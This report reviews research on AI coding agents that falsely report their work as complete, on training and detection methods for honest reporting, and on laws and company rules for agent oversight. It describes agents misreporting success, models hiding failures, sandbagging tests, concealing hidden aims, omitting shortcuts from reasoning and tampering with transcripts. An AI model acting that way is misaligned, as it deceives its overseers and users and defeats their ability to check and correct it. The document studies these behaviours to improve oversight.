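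Within the largest category, 110 claims overstated how complete the work was. In another 71, an agent promised behavior that the software didn't deliver under some condition, such as an unusual input. In 56, an agent treated an intermediate result as proof of the final one. For example, after a user reported that some database tables were missing, the agent added instructions to create them and reported that this "ensures tables exist". The user saw the same errors after a restart, because each new instruction began with a comment and the program skipped the whole instruction as if it were a comment.

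This resembles the Three Mile Island lamp, because the agent had given the instruction but hadn't checked the tables. Many of the unfaithful claims accompanied real edits and passing tests, which makes them hard to spot. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found cruder examples. In one session, an agent reported "All tests pass" when its commands had only searched the text of the test files. In another, it reported uploading its changes, but the log contained no upload.

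The four shares cover only unfaithful claims that a user noticed and an agent admitted. Users can easily see that a button is missing, but they may never notice a wrong explanation of why something broke. Overstated success could therefore make up less than 69% of all unfaithful claims.

Users took an average of 4.29 further turns to deal with an unfaithful claim. The agents' work in those turns, including running commands, took an average of 12.71 minutes. The median was 5.57 minutes, but one case in ten took more than 32 minutes. These times exclude the gaps before a user's next message, so they leave out most of the time people spent reading, checking and typing.

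Users also became more annoyed. A language model classified 40% of the messages in these exchanges as dissatisfied, compared with 18% in other sessions, and the figure was still 31% without the first complaints. Some of the annoyance must have been about the software, which would have been just as broken if the agent had reported honestly. But these figures leave out every false claim that nobody noticed, and some of those may have done much more harm.

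None of this shows that the agents meant to mislead anyone, since an agent that never looked at the result can write the same false sentence as one that is hiding a failure. There is some evidence of concealment elsewhere. According to *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026), OpenAI reported in September 2026 that, during training, its models had sometimes written notes telling their later selves to hide failures.

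### What developers complain about

Tang and colleagues compared false reports with the other ways coding agents fail their users. They used a language model to search 20,574 sessions, 5,785 from SWE-chat and 14,789 from another source, for episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. In a second pass, the model removed nearly half of the candidates, leaving 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

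| Problem | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the developer's rules | 38.33% | Turning a small change to one database column into a full migration |
| Misreading what the developer wanted | 26.95% | Adding endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages |
| Inaccurate self-reporting | 22.58% | Reporting that 10 of 10 tasks were complete just before the feature failed |
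| Faulty code | 17.82% | Adding a test that expected the wrong year |
| Misdiagnosing the problem | 11.56% | Blaming old settings for errors that were in the code |
| Doing more than the developer asked | 10.20% | Changing the shape of some slides when asked why one was landscape |
| Errors in running commands | 2.87% | Using a command format that the system didn't accept |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode could involve several problems. The 22.58% is a share of complaints, so it doesn't show how often agents' reports are false. A false report that fooled the developer completely wouldn't be in the data.

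Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, while the share that involved inaccurate self-reporting rose. Agents were getting better overall, but their reports didn't seem to be improving as fast as their code. Because the total fell, the rising share doesn't necessarily mean there were more false reports. The rise also wasn't statistically significant when agents inside code editors and command-line agents were analyzed separately. Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 27% of episodes with command-line agents and 20% with editor agents, and most command-line sessions came late in the period. A shift toward command-line agents could therefore explain part of the rise.

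Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code and claims of completion, which are easier to measure than honest reporting. That would fit the pattern, but their study couldn't test it.

In 90.50% of the episodes, the developer lost nothing more than effort or trust, and only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. The researchers warn against taking much comfort from this, because developers were watching and objecting. Among the episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed 91.49% after a complaint and only 2.99% on its own. The 2.99% is a poor guide to how often agents correct themselves, because the researchers found episodes by looking for complaints and would usually have missed mistakes that an agent fixed before anyone objected.

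### Shared data and model judges

All four studies used language models to read more text than people could have, with mixed success. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich asked a model whether the log supported each claim, then checked 99 of its answers by hand. The model found support for 67% of these claims, but the human reader for only 36%. They agreed on 55 of the 99, and would have agreed on about 45 by chance, given how often each answered yes.

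Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible. Here it is (55 − 45) / (99 − 45), or 0.185, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusions from the model's result that 35.3% of all claims lacked support. That figure isn't comparable to Yang and colleagues' 37.24%, because it is a share of claims rated by an unreliable model, while theirs is a share of reports that people had checked.

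CTXGAP depended even more heavily on a single model, which chose the facts, wrote the questions, answered them and did much of the grading. That model may have favored exact details, such as file names, that matter more in a test than in supervision. When Xu and colleagues repeated the measurement with a different model in all of these roles, the gap between the reports and the full context was 39.8 points, close to the original 40.7. The 37 tasks weren't a random selection and included too many easy ones. In a larger set of 76 tasks the gap was 43.8 points, so the choice of tasks probably didn't inflate the gap.

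The other three studies are not fully independent. They all used SWE-chat, and Yang and colleagues found their challenged claims by starting from episodes that Tang and colleagues had already labeled, so an oddity in that collection could affect several of the results. The developers in SWE-chat had chosen to make their logs public, and 83% of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied used Claude Code. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes similar behavior from one researcher's personal experience, including agents that oversell their work and fail to mention problems, mostly on larger or harder tasks. That account is useful because it comes from outside the collection, but it is one person's impression.

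The evidence also comes entirely from programming. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for records of agents doing other kinds of work, but one collection they examined included the agents' actions but not their words. Software is probably among the easiest work to check, because a developer can run the tests or look at the pull request. A person who asks an agent to research a market or plan an event has fewer ways to catch a false report that the work is done, and nobody yet knows how often agents give such reports in these kinds of work.

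## Attempts to make agents' reports truthful

Agents leave much of their work out of their reports, and more than a third of the reports Yang and colleagues sampled contained an unfaithful claim. Researchers have tried training models to report honestly, comparing reports with execution logs, and changing what the reports contain. Some supervisors can also read the reasoning a model writes while it works, but training can make that reasoning less informative.

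### A separate reward for honesty

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader is often another model, called a judge, and it can miss flaws. A program that only appears to work may therefore score as well as one that does. If the grader also reads the agent's report, admitting the flaw lowers the score, so training favors reports that omit it.

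OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove this incentive. After answering, the model is told to write a "confession", a second report that lists what the answer should have achieved, assesses whether it did so, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgments. A judge scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the score for the answer.

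Suppose a faulty answer has earned 1 point because the grader missed the fault, and an honest confession earns another point. If confessing cancels the first point, the model gains nothing by confessing, but if the answer and the confession are scored separately, it keeps the first point and earns the second. In Crawford and Sobel's analysis, a receiver can't believe exact reports from a biased sender. The separate reward is meant to remove that bias from the confession, though not from the answer.

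The model could still try to fool the judge that reads the confession. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that telling the truth is usually easier. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so cheating earns more reward on average. Even if a false confession also works half the time, an honest one earns more as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. That should be easy, because the model can show exactly how it cheated, and the judge has to confirm only one fault rather than search for every possible one.

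OpenAI tested this argument by deliberately using a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write text with a set number of words in each sentence. In one letter, the sentences were supposed to alternate between 12 and 18 words, and the model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after them without making sure the counts were right. During training, the judge became worse at spotting answers that broke the rule. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet the confessions became more accurate. By the end, the model confessed in nearly 100% of cases where it had broken the rule. This supports the argument, though a wrong word count is an unusually easy fault to describe and check.

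OpenAI also tested a version of GPT-5 Thinking on several sets of tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model broke its instructions and didn't confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong, so the share of violations it confessed to depends on how often it broke its instructions. If it broke them in half of the cases, it confessed to about 91% of its violations, but if it broke them in only a tenth, it confessed to 56%.

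Almost all the missed failures happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realize it had made a mistake. This eases the worry about deliberate deception, but a confused coding agent can still mislead its supervisor. In the pull request case, the agent apparently hadn't looked at the pull request before reporting "Done", so it may not have known of any failure to confess. A confession would have helped only if listing the requirements had led the agent to notice that it hadn't checked one of them.

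Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to identify the instruction it had broken and less likely to say only that it was unsure. The opposite seemed to happen in one test, where a high score would have prevented the model's release and the model gave wrong answers on purpose. Many of its confessions admitted the wrong answers but didn't explain that it was trying to keep its score down. A supervisor would know that the answers were wrong but not that the model was hiding its ability, which is much more important.

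The main objection to confessions is that a judge can reward only the honesty it recognizes. Suppose a judge would notice a model's tampering with a measurement once in 100 attempts, but would misunderstand a full explanation of the tampering once in 20 attempts and mark it as inaccurate. The model would then score higher on average by confessing to something trivial and leaving out the tampering. Confessions are therefore likely to work better for obvious shortcuts than for subtle ones. They also report misbehavior without preventing it. OpenAI describes its experiments as a proof of concept that used relatively little computing power and data.

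### From admitting mistakes to revealing hidden aims

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested whether a model would also reveal an aim that its instructions told it to keep secret. They used self-report fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a model reporting on itself, in this case 770 short conversations based on 385 high-school questions. GPT-4.1 learned to answer correctly in half of the conversations and wrongly in the other half, then to reply honestly when the user asked whether its answer was true.

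None of these examples involved a secret. The researchers then gave the model four longer tasks, each with an open aim and a hidden one, and questioned it afterwards. In one task, it had to book flights for conference visitors but secretly use only American Airlines, which was far more expensive. In another, it had to plan a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outside email address.

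GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden aim before the training. Afterwards, it almost always admitted to one, and it falsely reported one in at most 1% of cases. Its F1 score for revealing hidden aims rose from 0 to 0.98, out of a possible 1. The researchers also divided each hidden aim into three details and questioned the model to recover them. They recovered 28% to 100% of the details from the trained model, depending on the task, and none from the original.

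Questioning worked best when it started with a multiple-choice question and moved gradually to open ones. Starting with an open question led to more denials. Asking whether the model had done anything harmful worked less well than asking directly about a hidden aim. A supervisor who asks "Is everything all right?" may therefore learn less than one who asks about something specific.

The training worked only when the model learned to make the mistakes as well as admit them. When Li and colleagues supplied the wrong answers and trained the model only on the admissions, it revealed no details of its hidden aims. They also used very hard questions to which the model consistently gave the same wrong answer. Training the model to say these answers were wrong removed most of the training's benefit, while training it to say they were right, as it apparently believed, restored much of it. The method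 therefore seems to encourage a model to report what it believes, even if that belief is false.

Another possible explanation for the admissions is that the trained model had become worse at obeying orders to keep secrets. When a user's instructions conflicted with its developer's, it followed the developer's in only 61% of cases, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this contributed but probably wasn't the main cause, and they recommend tests in which an honest answer doesn't require disobedience.

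The more serious limitation is that the hidden aims were written in the model's instructions, where it could read them while answering. A model might acquire an aim during training without being able to describe it, and the experiment doesn't show that questioning would reveal such an aim. The training also had little effect on how often the model completed the hidden aims or escaped a monitoring program's notice.

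### Checking reports against the log

A program can compare a report with the execution log without relying on the agent to be honest or notice its own mistakes. Yang and colleagues built such a program, FaithDetector, which uses the model GPT-6 Astra. It receives a work report and the log of everything that happened before the report, picks out the checkable claims, and labels each one faithful or unfaithful, with the evidence and a reason. They based its checks on the kinds of unfaithful claim they had already found.

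They compared it with a simpler method, in which they gave the same model the same material and asked it, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The test covered 2,356 claims that people had already labeled. The percentages Yang and colleagues report correspond to roughly these numbers of claims.

| Result | FaithDetector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found | 421 | 289 |
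| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged | 42 | 78 |

FaithDetector's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims, was 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the simple question. FaithDetector scored 97.21% on faithful claims and 88.91% on unfaithful ones, which are harder to identify and matter more to a supervisor. It missed about one in eight unfaithful claims.

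FaithDetector caught one claim that a list had "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls. The code actually required the user to press a "Load more" button. The simple question didn't catch this. FaithDetector could also be too strict. In one case, an agent ran a standard installation command and reported that the command had created a particular file, as it normally does. FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent hadn't checked for the file afterwards, but the people labeling the claims accepted it.

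The comparison doesn't show which part of FaithDetector produced the improvement. FaithDetector had a list of common faults and a procedure for checking each claim, while the simpler method had only a brief question. Developers might get much of the benefit by writing a more detailed question. Yang and colleagues also warn that their labels and the detector may share some errors, and they recommend using the detector to support a human reviewer, not to replace one.

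### Why "the tests pass" needs a test run

Supervisors could check an agent's claims more easily if each claim linked to the action that supports it. But an agent might report "the tests pass" and link to an edit that added a test. The edit doesn't show that the new test passes, or even that the agent ran it. To support the claim, the link has to lead to the command that ran the tests and to the results.

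If an agent runs the tests at step 40 and changes the code at step 45, the results apply to an older version. The link should therefore identify the version the agent tested, and the agent should run the tests after the last change that could affect the result. The link should also show which tests ran, because readers usually take "the tests pass" to mean that all of them do.

A correct link may support only part of what an agent claims. In one case, an agent had to make sure that new, rebuilt and recovered database tables all received the same indexes, which help a program find data quickly. Two relevant tests passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete". But the code stopped before adding the indexes if a table already had a certain kind of key. A link to the test results would have supported the claim that two index tests passed, but not that the whole task was complete. Yang and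 colleagues suggest that a claim should identify the version it concerns, the conditions under which the agent checked it, the supporting record, and anything left unchecked.

These links are still mostly a design proposal, and nobody knows how much they would improve supervisors' decisions. Creating them automatically could be difficult, because the language model that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used to judge whether logs supported claims was unreliable. A wrong link could be worse than no link if it makes a false claim look as though someone had checked it.

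Training agents on a detector's results carries a further risk, because an agent might learn to write claims that the detector misses. Yang and colleagues point to Qwen-AgentWorld, in which researchers trained a model to predict what software tools would return. The model learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised the scores a judge gave them without making them more accurate.

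An agent could also avoid unfaithful claims by reporting very little. If the agent that wrongly reported a label in one of seven places had left out the whole claim, the developer wouldn't have known about the labels it did add. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest testing a reporting score on three accounts of the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious. The work should score the same each time, and the accurate account should get the best reporting score.

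### Changing what agents report

A report can agree with the log and still leave out a failed test or an unresolved risk. Xu and colleagues tested whether better reports need to be longer, using CTXGAP, their method of measuring how many questions a reader can answer from a report. They took the reports available at 129 points in agents' work and had them rewritten using the full log, at about the same total length. The original reports scored 67.2% and the rewritten ones scored 75.5%. A second set of rewrites, which concentrated on the kinds of information that reports often leave out, scored 75.7%, which is not meaningfully different from the first set.

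These gains of about eight points suggest that agents could use the space in their reports better. They would have to use it for detail, since adding another brief mention of an event hadn't improved the score.

In another experiment, Xu and colleagues kept the original reports and added different kinds of summary. The table's last column covers facts that a reader couldn't have inferred from other information.

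| Summary added to the reports | Typical length in characters | Score on all questions | Score on facts a reader couldn't infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 51.2% | 1.7% |
| Ordinary | 1,573 | 51.8% | 3.1% |
| Structured | 3,184 | 59.7% | 28.1% |
| Short, on information often left out | 1,461 | 56.4% | 11.0% |
| Long, on information often left out | 5,694 | 68.6% | 60.2% |

An ordinary summary barely helped, probably because it mostly repeated the reports. A slightly shorter summary that focused on what reports usually lacked helped more. The long version helped most, but it added about 900 words, which a busy developer might not read. Developers could start by asking agents for specific information, such as failed attempts and remaining risks, instead of a general summary.

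The main objection to these results is that language models, not people, read the reports and answered the questions. The equal-length rewrites also drew on the complete log, so they show what a better report could contain but not what an agent would write unprompted. A developer would still need to check a rewritten report against the log, because an informative report can contain false claims.

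### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text can give supervisors another account of the work, and it sometimes reveals a shortcut that the answer doesn't mention. In OpenAI's letter with the false word counts, for example, the model had written in its reasoning, "We should approximate but may not be exact." A supervisor who read this would have known to check the numbers.

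Developers can train a model's confessions to be honest, but a confession mainly covers what they thought to ask about. The model's written reasoning may reveal a problem that nobody expected, because the model writes it to help with the task, not to satisfy a judge. Barak and colleagues gave monitoring programs the confessions, the reasoning, or both. In many tests a program did worse with confessions than with the reasoning, though in some the confessions improved its results. Many of the tests were about whether a hint or bias had influenced the model, not whether it had broken a rule, so they weren't a good match for confessions.

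A model's written reasoning is useful to a supervisor only if training hasn't taught the model to leave things out of it. In October 2026, Google described a case in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026) discuss the case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, their account of Google's safety work. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Cheng (2026) quotes them in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

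During this training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the actual number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 shortcuts at the start would have changed as follows.

| | Start of training | End of training |
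|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common. The penalty had discouraged the model from admitting to shortcuts, so someone who judged it by its written reasoning would have seen a large improvement, although it was probably cheating more.

Google also examined a similar run in which the grader couldn't see the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Both results come from a small experiment, and the training run wasn't used for any model that Google released, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere.

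The same thing could happen to work reports. If users give low ratings to reports that admit failures, and developers train agents on those ratings, the agents may learn to leave the failures out. Confessions are designed to avoid this by ensuring that an admission can't lower the score for the answer. Developers still need a separate way to discourage shortcuts, such as checking the finished work with tests the agent hasn't seen.

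Other factors may also make written reasoning less useful. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro was very good at controlling what appeared in its reasoning, but that nobody knew this when Google released it because the relevant test didn't exist yet. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the most capable models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. An earlier study from the institute, *Loss of Oversight* by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew partly on 25 interviews with experts to examine how AI systems could become harder to test before release, monitor in use, and investigate after an incident.

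OpenAI found that confessions remained effective when the model answered without writing any reasoning first, so they could be useful even if future models reason in neuralese. But a supervisor would then have no written reasoning to compare with the confession, and would have to rely more on the execution log and checks of the finished work.

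## What laws, standards and company rules require

A supervisor can check a work report against an execution log only if someone kept the log, and can stop a machine only if its designers provided a way to do so. For most AI agents, the developer still decides whether to provide either. Laws specify more for some other machines, including the picture that a self-driving car shows when the driver needs to take over.

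### Europe's rules for high-risk AI

The main duties in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 concern "high-risk" systems. These include systems used in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing, as well as safety components of some regulated products. If an employer buys a program that ranks job applicants, the Act calls the company that makes the program the "provider" and the employer the "deployer".

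Under article 12, the provider must build the program to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records should help people identify risks and monitor how the program works in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. The provider of the hiring program has more freedom to decide which events to log. Providers and deployers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months, and an authority can demand them from the provider.

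Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply clear and correct instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and how to read its logs. An employer that uses a hiring program receives most of this information as a manual. The employer can learn from the manual what a score of 40 generally means, but not that the program misread one applicant's employment dates.

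Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its results and override them. They also need a stop button or a similar way to halt the system in a safe state. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

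These articles cover much of what a supervisor needs, but none directly requires a system's reports on its own work to be true. For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own compliance before selling the system, though authorities can investigate later and impose fines.

The duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but European lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Even then, they won't cover most coding agents. Merging a pull request for an ordinary software company isn't on the high-risk list, so articles 12 to 14 wouldn't have required anyone to log the false "Done".

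### A takeover request fixed by law

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver does something else. The driver must be ready to take over when the system signals, and the regulation specifies how the system must do this.

| Time after the request starts | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Show a visual signal, with a sound, a warning the driver can feel, or both |
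| 4 seconds at the latest | Make the warning more urgent and, if the car is moving, include one the driver can feel |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | If the driver hasn't responded, start bringing the car to a stop |

The visual signal must include a picture of hands and a steering wheel. Once the car starts to stop itself, the signal must look more urgent, for example by flashing red, and the hazard lights come on. After a severe failure, the car may begin stopping without waiting ten seconds.

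The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 kilometers an hour, but a later amendment raised the limit to 130. At that speed, a car travels about 360 meters in ten seconds. For a foreseeable event, such as the end of the motorway, the system therefore has to request a takeover early enough for the car to stop if nobody responds. If a collision is imminent, the system has to brake or steer. Uber's test car in Tempe, by contrast, alerted its operator only 0.2 seconds before impact.

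The car also has to check that someone is there to receive the message. It must detect at least two kinds of signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. If it doesn't, it warns the driver and, after 15 seconds at most, asks the driver to take over. These signs resemble the positive evidence of understanding that Clark and Brennan observed in conversation, though a driver can blink without understanding the traffic.

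An approval authority has the system tested before the manufacturer can sell it in a country that applies the regulation. Each takeover request gives the driver a simple instruction. A recorder stores the time of the request and the type of cause, such as a system failure or an unavailable driver, so investigators can look up the reason.

Lawmakers could standardize this vocabulary because the message always calls for the same action. A coding agent might need its supervisor to choose between two designs, supply a password or approve a deletion, and no single picture could cover all of these. A law could still require a separate, prominent signal for a few requests, such as those to approve an action that nobody can undo. Like the car, the agent would need a safe default if nobody answered. For a deletion, the default would usually be to wait.

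### Standards for transparency and for agents

IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard from an international engineering association, grades how transparent a system is to different audiences, including users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Alan Winfield and colleagues, who helped draft the standard, explained in 2021 that each audience has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. A system can therefore score well for investigators and badly for users.

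Level 1 requires a user manual, and level 2 requires interactive training. Level 3 requires a function that lets the user ask why the system just did something and immediately get a brief explanation. At level 4, the user can also ask what the system would do in a given situation. At level 5, the system continuously explains its behavior and adapts to the user's needs.

The standard defines transparency as honest information about the causes of a system's behavior, in a form meaningful to its audience. A coding agent with a chat window appears to reach level 3 easily, because a developer can ask it why it did something. But the agent that deleted Jason Lemkin's database also answered such questions, and its answers were poor evidence of what had happened. An assessor can quickly confirm that a system has an explanation function, but would have to compare the explanations with a log to find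 out whether they are honest. Under the standard, designers, customers or regulators choose the level a system should reach.

Standards specific to AI agents are at an earlier stage. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology started an AI Agent Standards Initiative. It also asked for comments on how organizations should identify agents, limit what they may do and keep records of their actions. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been drafting a standard for AI system logs, ISO/IEC 24970. A standard for when an agent may report a task as finished would be harder to write than one for identifiers or log formats, which standards bodies have long experience with and software can check automatically.

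### Company rules for their own models

Some AI companies have published rules for how their models should behave. In September 2026, Microsoft AI, the division that builds Microsoft's own models, released a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct. The draft should guide model development in 2027 and beyond, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). It bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026). It also bars them from using neuralese to reason or to communicate with other AI systems.

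Baronchelli quotes the code's argument: "[I]f humans can't understand it, humans can't oversee it." This makes more sense if "it" means the messages and reasoning a supervisor relies on. Applied to the whole system, the claim is too strong, because a drone's supervisor can do the job without understanding the flight software, and every language model already calculates with numbers that nobody can read directly. Understanding the messages and reasoning is necessary for good oversight but doesn't guarantee it, since a supervisor can understand a report that is false.

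How easily anyone could check compliance with the ban on neuralese depends on what the term means. If it means only messages made of numbers, an engineer can check by inspecting how the system connects its models. But Baronchelli summarizes Microsoft's definition as AI reasoning or communication that is hidden from people or that they can't understand. This could also include steganography, which hides a message inside ordinary-looking text, and language that gradually changes until outsiders can't understand it. To rule these out, someone would have to study the messages themselves.

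Other companies' rules deal more directly with honesty. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to be honest with the people it works for and not to secretly do poor work on purpose. It also says Claude's visible reasoning should reflect the actual reasoning behind its answer. Claude's messages to other agents should be ones the people responsible would approve of if they fully understood them. This standard would cover misleading messages in plain English, which a ban on neuralese alone wouldn't.

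OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, tells models not to mislead users, to stay within an agreed scope when acting on their own, and to communicate side effects. An agent following these rules should disclose a side effect like the one in the Django case, where the agent didn't mention that its fix could crash some user accounts. The early 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework proposed automatic monitoring of a model's written reasoning, but warned that this might not be enough once models could reason effectively in ways people can't monitor.

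These documents set aims for training, and the company that writes them usually also judges whether its models meet them. Models don't always follow the rules their developers write. OpenAI, for example, found that some of its models had left notes telling their later selves to hide failures, and the public knows this because OpenAI chose to publish it. An outside auditor with access to logs could test the same rules without relying on the company to report bad results.

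### The cost of readable messages

A ban on neuralese can slow agents down. In experiments, teams of agents that exchanged numbers worked about four times as fast as teams that used text. If this held for ordinary work, an hour-long task would take 15 minutes, and ten such tasks would save seven and a half hours. But if one of those ten tasks went wrong and someone had to find out why, the saving would disappear if unreadable messages made the investigation more than seven and a half hours longer. That would be unusual for a small programming error, but it is plausible when many agents have worked on a live system for days. The calculation also leaves out damage that a supervisor could have prevented by reading the messages in time.

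A company that promises to keep its models' reasoning readable may lose customers to competitors that don't, and this objection is harder to answer. Microsoft's code applies only to its own models, so a rival could accept less readable reasoning in return for speed or ability. Scribner cites reporting by The Information that some recent breakthroughs used techniques that make models' thinking less visible. Microsoft's Brad Smith has likewise written that leading AI companies are building models that increasingly reason internally, which makes them difficult to monitor.

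A law that applied to every company would reduce this problem. Microsoft's December 2026 report to US lawmakers, *AI Safety Can't Wait*, asks for several such laws. According to Baronchelli, it argues that the ability to monitor advanced agents should be a condition of giving them more autonomy in research and development. Companies would then have a reason to keep their agents readable, because they could not otherwise let them do more research alone. The burden would also fall mainly where Microsoft sees a particular danger, in AI driving successive rounds of AI development without meaningful human oversight.

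Microsoft's proposals, which aren't law, include mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release and limits on autonomous AI research that become stricter as the risk grows. Giella (2026), in *Microsoft warns AI companies can't be trusted to police themselves*, lists five requests, from legal limits on the most dangerous abilities to closer international cooperation. Microsoft builds models and sells the computing power they run on, so it has a commercial interest in how lawmakers respond. That is a reason to examine the details, but it doesn't make the argument about monitoring wrong.

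### Testing whether people understand

"Understandable" is a vague legal requirement, and developers tend to find their own systems' messages clear. The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring that a system's output make sense to its deployers. But a hiring manager and a software engineer might both be deployers and need very different explanations.

Regulators could borrow the factual questions that researchers used to measure awareness in the experiments with unmanned vehicles. They could give real status reports to people who would normally supervise the system and ask them what the system had finished, what remained uncertain and whether they would stop it. An examiner would then compare the answers with the log. Some reports should describe failed work, because a supervisor who always answers "finished" would otherwise score well. Developers might learn to write reports that suit the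 test, so the examiner would need to change the tasks regularly.

A more basic objection is that ordinary words may not fit what a machine has to report. In *Position*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that people and machines have different concepts, and conclude that people can't understand AI using only their existing vocabulary. They propose new words for human concepts that machines need to learn and for machine concepts that people need to learn. If they are right, a rule limiting agents to familiar English could make their reports less precise.

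Messages can include new words and still be readable if someone defines the words and supervisors learn them. Doctors and pilots already work this way. Keeping up is harder when agents coin the words themselves. In the simulated towns that Baronchelli's group studied, agents could build a tool and have their town vote to register it. Any agent could then call it by name. The agents built 50 tools, 29 of which were used by at least eight of a town's ten agents. A supervisor could inspect the code behind each name, which is easier than guessing what a phrase means, but would have to keep checking for new names. A practical rule might require agents to maintain a glossary and have a person approve any term before it appears in a status report.

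### Records the agent can't edit

A required report can still be false. Regulation 157 avoids much of this risk because the car's request for the driver to take over is an instruction rather than a report, and a separate recorder stores what happened. For AI agents, the closest equivalent is a record kept by someone other than the agent.

In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed three measures for overseeing AI agents. The first is an agent identifier, which shows anyone dealing with the agent that it is an AI and can also show which agent it is and who is responsible for it. The second is real-time monitoring, in which software checks an agent's activity and flags or blocks problems such as a leak of private data. The third is an activity log, which records the agent's inputs and outputs so that people can investigate later.

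These measures could have helped in the pull request case. The service that hosted the code would have logged the agent's identifier and the branch that received the upload. Monitoring software could have compared that branch with the one the pull request followed and blocked the agent's "Done" message when they differed. If the software had missed the mismatch, the developer could still have found it in the log without asking the agent.

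Microsoft's report similarly proposes that every agent have its own identity, an accountable owner, a defined purpose and only the permissions its task requires. Controls outside the model should enforce these limits, monitor important actions and keep records that others can verify. Baronchelli notes that the report calls for independent evidence because what a model reports can differ from what it does. The report's example is the Hugging Face break-in, where some agents looked into tampering with their own transcripts. A log protects against this only if the agent has no permission to change it.

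For the most serious uses, Microsoft also wants an external "safety brake" that can pause, isolate or shut down a system. The choice matters because shutting down an agent halfway through moving a database could leave records split between the old location and the new one, while isolating it would cut off its access but preserve its state for investigators. Microsoft wants the brake tested in advance, which is sensible because a supervisor may get only one chance to use it.

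Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* describes tools that developers can already use to test agents against a company's policies, place controls at critical points in their work and monitor what they do. These controls work only where someone has installed them. Chan and colleagues point out that people can run agents on their own computers, with no central company to keep a log. Cloud providers might then have to keep records, or websites might refuse agents without identifiers. Either measure would give these businesses more power and more information about what people do, so a rule on agent logs would also need limits on who can read the logs and how long they can be kept.

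Outside records also can't replace readable messages. A log may show that an agent deleted a file, but not whether it did so by mistake, on instruction or to hide a failure. A supervisor with only the log might respond the same way in all three cases. The agent's explanation may be false, but a supervisor can check the log for actions that contradict it.

Governments also need reports, and Microsoft wants governments to distinguish between two kinds. Companies would have to report certain critical incidents defined by law, but could choose to share near misses and warning signs under legal protection. Countries would agree on categories and on common fields for describing an incident. Without a shared definition, one company might report a false "Done" that led to lost data as a critical incident, while another might file it as an ordinary software fault.
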